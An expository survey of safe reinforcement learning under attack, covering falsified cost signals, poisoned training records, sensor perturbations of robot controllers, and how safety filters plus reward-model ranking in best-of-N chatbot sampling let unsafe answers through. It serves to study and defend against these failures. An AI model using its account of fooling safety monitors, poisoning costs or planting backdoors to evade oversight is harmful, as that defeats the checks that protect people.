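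Under bandit feedback, violation is still of order √T + C, but regret is worse, at order √T + C√T. This is because the learner gets information about an action only by taking it, so it has to spend some rounds trying every action. At T = 10,000 and C = 100, the limit on regret comes to 10,100, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 10,000. Trying each action for 1,000 rounds instead of 100 lowers that limit to about 2,000 but raises the limit on violation from 200 to about 1,100. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some extra loss of this kind is unavoidable.

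Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) return to problems with states in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*. Their algorithm handles costs that change both randomly and adversarially, and it works without advance information about which behaviour is safe.

### Real changes and false readings

In all of these constrained problems, the costs really do change. If the fast route has a reading of 0.7 during roadworks, that is because it is more dangerous that day, and the 0.7 counts towards the violation. When the signal is manipulated, the route's true cost stays at 0.7 while someone changes the reading to 0.2, and the people on the pavement are no safer. A theorem that limits violation on the readings does not by itself limit their injuries.

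The same ambiguity exists in the earlier work on rewards. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the corruption budget C, with examples such as fake restaurant reviews and click fraud, in which bots imitate people clicking on online adverts. In its model, the learner actually receives the corrupted reward. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) argues that this is the wrong measure for those examples, because an advertising platform doesn't care about fake clicks. It judges the learner on the true rewards, as does *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020).

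A learner's regret can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in true rewards or in corrupted readings. Gupta and colleagues consider two options, one always worth 1 and the other always worth 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the two readings. The total corruption is about C, and the readings from these rounds contain no information about which option is better. Any learner can therefore lose about C in true reward, even if it knows C. But when regret is measured in the readings, some standard algorithms have regret of only about √T over T rounds, regardless of C, because false gains in the swapped rounds offset real losses in the others. If the options are instead a harmless route and one that does 1 unit of harm per use, the same coin tosses can lead any learner to cause about C units of harm.

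### From the readings to the true cost

There is a simple way to carry the guarantee over, if the designer can limit the total falsification. Suppose the true costs are fixed. For each episode t, let f be the total gap between true cost and average reading, added up over all actions in all states. In the model of Stradi and colleagues, a policy takes each action in each state at most once per episode. The policy's true expected cost c is therefore at most its measured expected cost m plus f, and it follows that

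max(0, c − d) ≤ max(0, m − d) + f.

If c is within the budget, the left side is zero and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the left side is c − d, which is at most (m − d) + f. Adding up the episodes, with F as the sum of all the f's, gives

true violation ≤ measured violation + F.

The measured violation is of order √T + C, where C is computed from the readings. Because the true costs are constant, the best-fitting constant is at least as close to the readings as the true costs are, so the part of C that comes from costs is at most F. If the rewards are stable, the true violation is then of order √T + 2F. For 10,000 episodes, this is 300 when F is 100 and 2,100 when F is 1,000, again ignoring the hidden factors.

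The √T + C part requires the adversary to fix the readings for every possible action before the learner draws its actions for that episode, though the adversary may use everything it has seen in earlier episodes. An adversary that waits to see the action can do the same damage with far less falsification. Suppose the robot takes a certain route on 1% of its trips, and an adversary wants to hide a cost of 1 on each of those trips. If it commits in advance, it must falsify that route's reading in all 10,000 episodes, for a total of 10,000. A depot worker who edits the log after each trip needs to change only about 100 entries.

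*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies this late adversary when it changes rewards. If the learner knows the total C, wider margins still work, though the loss can be K times C, where K is the number of actions. If it doesn't know C, the paper's algorithm can fail completely once the total reaches about √T, which is 100 in 10,000 rounds. The attacker makes the best option look bad whenever the learner tries it. The learner soon stops trying it, so the attacker rarely has to act again. Choosing at random, a common defence against adversaries, doesn't help when the adversary sees the choice first.

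Many algorithms also divide each reading by the probability of the action, to make up for how rarely they take it. A false reading of an action with a 1% probability is then multiplied by 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) replaces these weights for problems where the reward is a weighted sum of an action's features. The algorithm's loss from corruption is on the order of the number of features times C, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, but it requires C as an input. Neither paper includes a safety constraint.

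The inequality between true and measured violation holds on average even against a late adversary, where F is the number of readings the adversary changed. The adversary may need very few false entries to make the safe route look dangerous, and this may push the robot onto a dangerous route for the rest of the run. But the readings from the dangerous route are still accurate, so the harm appears in the log. To hide the harm as well, the adversary has to falsify an entry for every trip on that route.

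### A meter with a constant error

F measures the distance from the truth, and C measures the distance from the constant that best fits the readings. If a meter is always wrong in the same way, that constant is the wrong reading. Suppose a route has a true cost of 0.8, the budget is 0.5, and the robot takes the route in all 10,000 episodes. Its true violation is 3,000. The table compares four meters that measure everything else correctly.

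| Meter | C | F | Measured violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 0.8 throughout | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Reads 0.3 in 100 episodes, otherwise 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 2,970 |
| Reads 0.8 in 100 episodes, otherwise 0.3 | 50 | 4,950 | 30 |
| Reads 0.3 throughout | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |

The last meter has a C of zero, like the accurate one. A learner using it has the strongest guarantee in the theory, yet may take the dangerous route on every trip. With the third meter, C counts the 100 correct readings as the corruption. Stradi and colleagues define C to measure how much the costs vary, so a low C is not evidence that the signal is accurate.

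As with Everitt's no-free-lunch theorem, no learner could find the constant error from the readings alone. The designer needs some outside check on F, such as inspecting the robot for damage after a few randomly chosen trips.

Such checks work best where C is least useful. One accurate inspection exposes a meter that is wrong on every trip. If someone falsifies only 1% of trips, 50 random inspections will miss all of them about 60% of the time, but the falsified trips add at most about 100 to the true violation over 10,000 episodes if each hides a cost of no more than 1. If someone falsifies 10% of trips, 50 inspections will miss them all only about once in 200 times. These odds assume that the person altering the readings can't tell which trips will be inspected. Someone who can tell can avoid detection by leaving those trips alone, as in the third row of the table.

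## Controllers trained on falsified costs or attacked through their sensors

A controller is a policy that operates a machine, such as a robot or a car. An outsider who wants the machine to do harm can falsify the cost records the controller is trained on, so that it learns the wrong behaviour. The outsider can also interfere with the sensors the controller uses in operation, in which case even a well-trained controller may take an action that would be safe only in a different situation.

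### Learning from falsified costs

*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) analyses how falsified costs affect Q-learning, a standard training method. A Q-value is the learner's estimate of the total discounted cost of taking a given action in a given state and then acting to minimise cost. After each step, the learner moves this estimate towards the cost it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The final policy takes the action with the lowest Q-value in each state. The learner's only objective is to minimise cost, without a separate reward or a cost budget.

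Huang and Zhu analyze an attacker who alters the cost of each action in each state in the same way every time and keeps the altered costs within some limit. They prove that Q-learning still converges, but to the Q-values that would be correct if the false costs were real. Stable training therefore doesn't show that the recorded costs are accurate. An attacker who wants the learner to adopt a particular policy needs it to converge.

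If every cost is off by at most e, every Q-value is off by at most e/(1 − g), where g is again how much each step counts relative to the one before it. This bound is the same as the margin for bounded errors in a constrained problem.

Huang and Zhu prove a similar bound for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the total cost of one fixed policy. A constrained method compares this estimate with its budget. In a simulation with 20 positions in a row, they changed the recorded cost of the last position from 1 to 20. The estimates for other positions also became inaccurate, partly because the learner fitted a single curve to all 20 positions.

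### How far the costs must move

Suppose a robot chooses on every trip between a slow route with a true cost of 2 and a fast route with a true cost of 6, and the discount factor g is 0.9. The Q-value of the slow route is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and the Q-value of the fast route is 6 + 0.9 × 20 = 24. To make the robot prefer the fast route, an attacker must move at least one of these values by at least 2. A falsification of e moves a Q-value by at most 10e, so no falsification below 0.2 can change the policy. Huang and Zhu call the range of falsifications too small to produce the attacker's policy the robust region.

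In this example the guarantee is ten times too cautious. The attacker actually has to change both costs by 2, so that each route's falsified cost is 4. Errors in later costs don't affect the choice, because the robot faces the same two routes on the next trip whichever one it takes now.

The guarantee is exact if the first choice is permanent. Suppose the robot must choose one of two districts and work there forever, at a true cost of 2 per trip in the first and 2.4 in the second. The Q-values are again 20 and 24. If an attacker adds 0.2 to every reading in the first district and subtracts 0.2 in the second, both appear to cost 2.2 per trip and the robot is indifferent. If the attacker shifts both readings any further, the robot chooses the worse district.

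If two actions are nearly tied, a tiny falsification can switch the policy from one to the other. But the false costs can make the best policy look worse by at most e/(1 − g) and the chosen one look better by at most the same amount, so the robot's true total cost is at most 2e/(1 − g) above the minimum. For the two districts this bound is 4, which is exactly the difference between their total costs.

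Huang and Zhu's earlier paper, *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019), applies the theory to a dam. A controller operates the valve to a turbine, and an attacker wants it to keep the valve shut when the reservoir is full, causing an overflow. The paper calculates that the attacker must change at least one cost by 3.532 or more. An exact solution of the example puts the required change at about 17.7, even if the attacker can alter every cost. The example also shows that false costs at one water level can change what the valve does at another, so checking only the records for a full reservoir is not enough.

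An attacker may also want to limit the total amount of falsification over a long run. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies this for false rewards. An attack needs little falsification if the attacker can leave the target policy's rewards alone and falsify only those of the alternatives, because the learner soon stops trying the alternatives. In some problems, falsifying only the alternatives cannot work. Suppose a robot models cost as proportional to distance, and the attacker wants it to take a two-kilometre route instead of a one-kilometre route. Falsifying only the shorter route's readings cannot make the model rate the longer route as less costly, so the attacker would have to falsify the longer route's readings on every trip.

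The paper gives an exact test for whether an attack that needs little tampering exists when rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. The researchers checked it on learned linear models of three control tasks. Attacks achieved the attacker's goal in at least 97% of the models classed as vulnerable and failed in at least 88% of those classed as robust. The guarantee may not hold for the original tasks, which are not linear.

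### Repairing a controller trained on poisoned records

Many safe controllers learn from a fixed set of records because letting an untrained robot experiment is dangerous. In *Safe-RULE*, Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026) consider an attacker who inserts false records that make up 5% or 15% of the data. These records show a robot taking unsafe actions, but label them with zero cost and a high reward. A controller trained on this data underestimates the cost of the unsafe actions and starts to take them.

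Safe-RULE repairs the trained controller instead of training a new one. It keeps training the controller's reward and cost estimates as usual on the clean records. On the poisoned records, it lowers the reward estimates until they fall below a value that would be fairly low for clean data, and raises the cost estimates until they exceed the budget by a margin. It then adjusts the policy using the corrected estimates.

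Part of the policy update favours actions with a higher predicted cost in the states from the poisoned records. Jiang and colleagues intend this to move the policy away from the poisoned behaviour, but it is worrying in a safety method because a robot may visit those states.

They tested the repair on four learning methods and four simulated tasks. The table shows the average cost before and after the repair when 5% of the records came from a policy that maximised cost.

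| Learning method | Reaching a goal | Driving in a circle | Running under a speed limit | Pushing a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 31.1 → 17.5 | 88.8 → 10.2 | 50.8 → 21.4 | 35.7 → 14.4 |
| CPQ | 42.1 → 4.7 | 52.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.4 | 3.5 → 1.4 |
| BEAR-Lag | 208.0 → 8.9 | 64.6 → 3.9 | 101.3 → 5.8 | 31.5 → 7.4 |
| COptiDICE | 64.3 → 17.1 | 94.1 → 38.3 | 108.0 → 7.3 | 31.5 → 5.8 |

The repair lowered the cost in 80 of 96 settings across all three kinds of poisoned data and both proportions. The cost rose in 11 settings, but never above 8.5. A low cost can be misleading, however, because a controller may be harmless only because it fails at its task. Before the repair, the CPQ controller in the running task had a cost of zero for this reason, with a reward of about −3,000. The repair raised its reward to 933.

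Safe-RULE has to be told which records are poisoned. A designer who knows that could delete them and train again, so the main benefit is speed. With CPQ, the repair took between 5.5 and 9.2 minutes, while retraining took between 132 and 276. (The retrained controllers ran for ten times as many steps as the original ones, which may explain part of the gap.)

Finding the poisoned records is harder. A designer can check for false zeros by recomputing the cost if it depends only on the robot's recorded position and speed, but there may be nothing to recompute it from if it came from a contact sensor or a person. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which offers guarantees for learning from fixed records, also depends on correct labels, in this case marking whole runs as over or within budget. Its experiments took these labels from the benchmark's own cost function, so they did not test the effect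 of false ones.

*PNAct* (2025) demonstrates backdoors in safe reinforcement learning, which leave a controller behaving safely until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears.

### Why a correct cost function does not help

Suppose a car earns more reward the faster it goes, and each step above 10 metres per second incurs a cost of 1. The trained policy accelerates until the speedometer reads just under 10. If the speedometer now reads 0.5 too low, the car travels at almost 10.5 and incurs the cost at every step.

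The cost function is still correct and would give each of these steps a cost of 1, but the policy doesn't use it when choosing actions. The policy learned from the cost function during training what to do at each speed, and it is now doing what it learned for a different speed. A safety check that predicted the cost of each action before allowing it would also fail if it relied on the same speedometer. The car also earns more reward than before, so an operator who watched only the reward would think it was doing well.

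Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, showed that this problem is general. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best feasible policy. Every tempting policy exceeds the budget, since otherwise it would be the best feasible policy. So if false observations make a robot earn more than the best feasible policy, they also make it exceed the budget.

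When tempting policies exist, the best feasible policy uses the whole budget, provided that policies can choose at random between two ways of behaving. If some budget were left over, the designer could mix in a little of a tempting policy and earn more reward. The courier's coin toss, for example, had an average cost of exactly 4 on a budget of 4. Any increase in cost would put such a policy over budget.

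Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage when small changes in the observation cause only small changes in the choice of action. Suppose each step costs at most 1, and false observations can shift at most 1% of the probability from some actions to others. With g = 0.9, the true cost exceeds the budget by at most about 2.7, out of a possible total of 10. With g = 0.99, the limit on the excess is about 990, which guarantees nothing because no policy can cost more than 100.

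The experiments used simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. In one task, the robots had to run between two boundaries without breaking a speed limit. In the other, they had to circle without leaving a safe area. The controllers used Stooke and colleagues' improved multiplier rule. In the running task, small false changes to the car's observations raised its average cost from 0.16 to 184 and its reward from 561 to 625.

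The attack aimed at raising reward increased both cost and reward in four of the six combinations of robot and task. In the other two, reward fell by 34% and 83%, so an operator might have noticed. An attack designed for ordinary reinforcement learning, which only disrupts the robot's actions, was often less dangerous because it kept the robot away from risky areas.

Hiding the cost function gives limited protection. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attackers inferred the constraint from examples of safe behaviour. In one comparison where they could also use the controller's network, average costs rose from at most 0.7 to between 69 and 267.

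### Training with false observations

Liu and colleagues propose adversarial training as a defence. During training, an opponent alters the robot's observations, within a limit, to try to raise either the cost or the reward. The robot acts on the altered observations, while the multiplier loop uses the true costs of the robot's actions. The limit starts small and grows, because a strong opponent at the beginning could stop the robot from learning the task. In the speed example, the car would learn to stay well below 10, since a reading of 9.8 might mean a true speed of 10.3.

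The next table compares an ordinary controller with one trained against the reward-raising opponent. The attacked cost is the highest of the controller's average costs under three kinds of attack.

| Robot and task | Ordinary: reward without attack | Ordinary: attacked cost | Defended: reward without attack | Defended: attacked cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 184.1 | 498 | 0.04 |
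| Drone, running | 346 | 79.0 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 703 | 120.7 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, circling | 447 | 89.2 | 275 | 2.2 |
| Drone, circling | 707 | 29.0 | 358 | 6.8 |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 187 | 80.6 | 123 | 5.7 |

The defence worked well, but it reduced the reward by 11% to 49% even without an attack. Training with random noise was not an adequate replacement, since the car trained that way still had a cost of about 184 under attack in the running task.

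A policy that stays within its cost budget against the worst possible cost-raising opponent is, in theory, safe against every opponent with the same attack limit. But training only approximates that worst opponent, so a stronger one than the policy trained against may exist.

### Attacks that build up over time

In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker whose changes to the observations are linked from one step to the next and can grow, like a position reading that drifts slowly to one side. Attackers in earlier work alter each observation separately.

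For each state, TCRL estimates which actions the policy might take if the observation were wrong by up to a fixed amount, rather than training against a particular attacker. It then trains a network to predict the total cost if the policy took the highest-cost of these actions at every step, and requires that total to stay within the budget. Two further constraints, meant to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict, limit how strongly successive rewards are correlated and how abruptly their distribution changes.

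Xu and colleagues compared TCRL with their own version of the 2022 defence, trained against a cost-raising opponent. The table gives average costs.

| Robot and task | 2022 defence, separate changes | TCRL, separate changes | 2022 defence, linked changes | TCRL, linked changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 8.6 | 15.6 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball, running | 4.6 | 6.6 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car, circling | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
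| Car, running | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

TCRL had a lower cost than the older defence against linked changes in all four tasks, but a higher cost against the cost-raising attack that the older defence had trained for. Its advantage against linked changes was large for the ball and small for the car. The paper's headline result, a cost about 190 times lower, is from the car's running task and compares TCRL with training on random noise.

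The safety gain came mainly from the worst-case cost estimate. Without it, the cost under linked changes rose from 1.6 to 27.6 for the running ball and from 0.2 to 20.5 for the running car. Removing the two constraints on rewards lowered the reward in every task but also reduced the cost to zero in two of them, so a designer who cared only about safety might leave the constraints out.

Tests against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger one. Certification methods, such as the one in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), are meant to calculate a level of performance that holds for every allowed change to the observations. This guarantee depends on the assumed limit on those changes. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) assumes that the learner is given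 this limit or an upper bound on it, and excludes attacks that change the meaning of the robot's observations by more than the limit allows.

That method also calculates its training targets from the robot's true state, which the robot will not know in operation. Adversarial training relies on true costs. A simulator can supply both. A designer who trains on a real robot needs sensors and cost records that the attacker cannot reach during training, even if the finished controller can tolerate false observations.

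## Language models constrained by a learned harm score

The harm in a chatbot's answer can't be measured directly, unlike a robot's collisions, which a simulator can count exactly. Developers therefore often use a second model, trained to predict how harmful people would find each answer. That model's output is the safety signal the constraint applies to.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harm because the two often conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

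Their annotators choose the more helpful of two answers and, separately, the more harmful one. They also label every answer safe or unsafe. A safe answer must pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm or financial crime. The helpfulness choices train a reward model. The harm choices and safety labels train a cost model, which gives each answer a score C. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the cost model predicts that:

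- people will find answer 1 more harmful than answer 2 with probability σ(C₁ − C₂);
- people will label an answer unsafe with probability σ(C).

A score of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. If two answers score 1 and −1, people should find the first more harmful 88% of the time. They should label the first unsafe 73% of the time and the second 27%.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score zero or less, but this is hard to enforce. They limited the average score instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The negative limit leaves a margin, but low scores can still offset high ones. If 90% of answers score −5 and the other 10% score 15, the average is −3, which meets the limit.

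Training uses the multiplier loop, with a moving average of the cost model's scores as the measured cost. The same scores also steer the chatbot, so the loop can't correct a score that is too low.

Between rounds, people correct the cost model. The researchers try to provoke the latest chatbot into harmful answers, annotators label the answers, and the researchers train a new cost model on the labelled answers. Three rounds reduced the share of harmful answers on a set of evaluation prompts from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B model to 2.45%. Human annotators judged which answers were harmful, so Dai and colleagues have good evidence that their method reduced harm itself as well as the score.

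The cost model told safe answers from unsafe ones with 95.6% accuracy in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, perhaps because the new prompts were harder. Annotators agreed on only 66.5% of safety comparisons, so some of the model's errors probably came from the labels, even if nobody misreported harm on purpose.

Later work constrains a different feature of the scores. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of scores with that of the original chatbot. It measures how far the score has fallen at each percentile and requires these falls to add up to at least a set amount. Rises count as zero, so large falls among mild answers can satisfy the constraint even if scores rise among the most harmful ones, although the method can give the highest percentiles more weight. The scores still come from a learned cost model.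 *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses human preference queries during training instead of fitting a reward model, and proves that training converges.

### A high-confidence guarantee about the score

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to Safe RLHF:

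1. The developer sets aside some prompts for testing.
2. The chatbot trains on the rest under a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the scores' standard deviation to their average.
3. The trained chatbot answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. The developer calculates an upper confidence limit on the average score. If the limit is within the budget, the method returns the chatbot. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

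Suppose the budget is 0 and the chatbot's answers to 400 test prompts have an average score of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 2. The 90% upper limit is −0.3 + 1.28 × 2/√400, or about −0.17, so the chatbot passes. With the same average and standard deviation on only 50 prompts, the limit would be about 0.06 and the chatbot would fail.

The theorem states that the method returns a chatbot whose average score exceeds the budget with a probability of at most δ, which is 10% in this example. The proof is short. The method can make this mistake only if the chatbot's real average score is above the calculated limit, and a valid confidence limit allows that with a probability of at most δ. (The limit used here also assumes that the average of the test scores follows a normal distribution.)

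This "real average" is the average of the cost model's scores over all prompts, so the theorem doesn't cover true harm. The test prompts can reveal that the chatbot did well on the training prompts by luck, but not that the cost model is wrong, because the same cost model scores the test answers. If it scored a harmful kind of answer −2 during training, it will score that kind of answer −2 again in the test.

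As with the robot's sensors, the guarantee applies to true harm only if the cost model's error is bounded. If the model underestimates harm by at most e on average, the true average harm is at most the budget plus e, with the same confidence. The cost model's accuracy on an older chatbot's answers doesn't establish e, because training has selected the new chatbot's answers for their low scores.

A developer could estimate e by asking people to label a sample of the new answers, but could then apply a confidence test directly to those labels. If people find no unsafe answers in a random sample of 300, the 95% upper limit on the share they would judge unsafe is about 1%. This limit doesn't depend on the cost model.

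The budget is also less meaningful here than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change the model's predictions about comparisons, so the comparisons don't determine which score separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues still use zero as the boundary in their experiments.

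In 30 trials with δ at 10%, the method never returned a chatbot that exceeded the budget. If the failure rate had been 10%, the probability of 30 successes would have been only about 4%. However, the researchers defined failure by the same cost model's scores on a larger set of prompts, so the trials tested the statistics but not the cost model. A small comparison judged by GPT-4 is more informative about harm. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's 46% of the time, and less harmless 29% of the time.

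The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts stay the same after release. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the budget. The chatbot trains to maximise

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d).

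An ordinary fixed penalty made the courier robot choose the same route every time. With the new objective and λ = 2, the robot's total is highest when it takes the fast route on half of its trips, so it settles on the correct mixture without any feedback.

If rewards lie between 0 and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy for the new objective exceeds the budget by at most ε. A larger excess would make the penalty greater than R and the policy's total negative. A policy within the budget incurs no penalty, so its total is at least zero and it would be the better choice. Pandit and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that may be as low as −R, but their proof works only if the best feasible policy's average reward isn't negative. Doubling λ to 2R/ε repairs the proof.

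The theorem applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. A tight guarantee also requires a large penalty. With R = 10 and ε = 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate value in practice. When they set λ to 30, all the answers in their test scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

The method again certifies the average output of a cost model, in this case a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe. To check the classifier, two chatbots answered 1,000 prompts, both the classifier and the cost model from Safe RLHF scored the answers, and human experts reviewed the answers that passed.

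| Chatbot | Cost model | Answers that passed | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Pandit and colleagues | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| Pandit and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The new cost model passed far more harmless answers than the older one, which often gave high harm scores to harmless answers containing words such as "dangerous". But the share of unsafe answers among those that passed was about the same for both models. Certifying the average score would not have revealed these 56 unsafe answers.

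Pandit and colleagues also argue that Safe RLHF has a structural flaw, because comparisons outnumber safety labels and can push a safe answer's score above zero. But the training objective that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' labels with every comparison. In Pandit and colleagues' example, one safe answer scores −0.9 and another is slightly more harmful. The published objective would give the second answer −0.45, which still counts as safe. The sensitivity to particular words is a real weakness, but it probably has another cause.

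### Choosing among many answers

A developer can also sample several answers to each prompt and return the best, without changing the chatbot. Pandit and colleagues do this with their penalty, usually choosing among ten answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues' *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a small set of prompts to find a suitable multiplier, then ranks answers by reward minus the multiplier times the cost. Its guarantee takes the reward and cost models as given, so it too applies to the learned cost.

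Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, ask what happens when those models are wrong. They study a procedure called constrained best-of-N:

1. The chatbot produces N independent answers to one prompt.
2. A safety model scores each answer, and the system discards any below a threshold b. (A high score means safe here.)
3. A reward model ranks the remaining answers, and the system returns the top one. If none remain, it returns nothing.

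Safety hacking occurs when the filter accepts an unsafe answer and the system returns it. How often this happens depends on contamination, which is the share of accepted answers that are unsafe, and amplification, which is the further increase that occurs when the reward ranking favours those unsafe answers.

A simple argument gives a lower bound on the probability of safety hacking. For any reward level t, let a be the probability that a single sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t, and let u be the same probability for an unsafe answer. If the N answers include at least one of the kind counted by u and none of the kind counted by a, the system returns an unsafe answer.

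The probability of drawing no safe answer above t is (1 − a)^N. The probability of drawing no answer of either kind above t is (1 − a − u)^N. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the cases with at least one unsafe answer above t and no safe one:

probability of safety hacking ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N.

Suppose no safe answer has a reward above t, but 1% of all sampled answers are unsafe, pass the filter and have a reward above t. Then a = 0 and u = 0.01, so the bound is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500.

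If some safe answers also exceed t, the bound at that level eventually falls as N grows, but a higher t may then give a better bound. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if t can be raised with N so that the expected number of safe answers above it falls to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. The outcome therefore depends on which group produces the most extreme rewards, even if that group is rare.

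### Why a small average error doesn't help

Better models would not necessarily solve the problem. The paper gives a counterexample with two possible answers. The chatbot gives a safe answer with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε. The safety model gives the safe answer a perfect score of 1 and the unsafe one a score of b, which is just enough to pass. Both answers have a true reward of zero, but the reward model gives the unsafe one a tiny positive reward.

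The system returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the N samples, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in 10,000 and b is 0.95, the safety model's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only 0.0095. The reward model's error can be arbitrarily small, since only the ranking matters. The system still returns the unsafe answer 63% of the time with 10,000 samples and 99% of the time with about 46,000.

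The average error describes the answers the chatbot ordinarily gives, but best-of-N looks for unusual ones. Better models help if N stays fixed. With 256 samples, the unsafe answer in this example is selected only about 2.5% of the time. But a developer who improves the filter tenfold and then samples ten times as many answers loses the benefit.

### A toy example

In the paper's main simulation, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The true reward is 0.8 for the safe answers and 0.2 for the unsafe ones that pass. The reward model adds random noise to these values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

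With one sample, the reward model doesn't affect which answer is returned, so the unsafe rate among returned answers should be 0.01/0.40, or 0.025. The simulation gave 0.023. With 8,192 samples, the simulated unsafe rate was 0.9996. The average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200, even though the system chose the answer with the highest predicted reward.

At that size, a batch contains about 3,195 safe answers and 82 unsafe ones that pass. The highest predicted reward among the safe answers is typically only about 1.5, because their noise is small, compared with about 2.6 among the 82 unsafe ones. A safe answer therefore almost never has the highest predicted reward, even though safe answers are better on average and 39 times as common.

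Several controls support this explanation. When the system picked at random among the accepted answers, the unsafe rate stayed near its starting level. When the noise was 0.2 for both groups, the unsafe rate fell to zero by 32 samples, because the reward model reliably ranked safe answers higher. With noise of 0.6 for the unsafe group, the unsafe rate was 69.7% at 8,192 samples. Large samples are therefore dangerous only if some unsafe answers pass the filter and the reward model sometimes greatly overrates them.

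### Tests on a language model

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto then tested the procedure on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and attacks on chatbots, after using another 179 to set parameters. The chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated 256 answers to each prompt. The filter was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, with a strict threshold of 0.95. The two reward models were Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project, and Skywork, a newer one. The researchers used a separate model, the HarmBench classifier, to determine which answers were actually unsafe.

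The system can return an unsafe answer either because no safe answer passed the filter or because at least one did but an unsafe answer outranked it. The table separates these two reasons and includes a repeat with Google's ShieldGemma filter. Rates are percentages of the cases in which the system returned an answer.

| Filter and reward model | Samples | Unsafe rate | No safe answer passed | Unsafe answer outranked safe ones |
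|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, either reward model | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

More samples make it much more likely that at least one safe answer passes. Competition from unsafe answers more than cancelled this benefit with Beaver, but not with Skywork. The candidates, the filter and the safety labels were the same for both reward models, so the difference between 13.4% and 6.8% comes entirely from the ranking. The rise with ShieldGemma is smaller, and less certain given standard errors of about one point on each rate.

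Beaver's training may explain the difference. Dai and colleagues trained it on judgements of helpfulness made deliberately without regard to harm, so it should tend to score an answer that complies with a harmful request above a refusal. This is reasonable during Safe RLHF training, where a penalty for harm balances the reward, but after a filter, nothing penalises the unsafe answers that got through. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto didn't test this explanation, but they found that Beaver gave very high rewards to unsafe answers more often than to safe ones, and that Skywork did the opposite.

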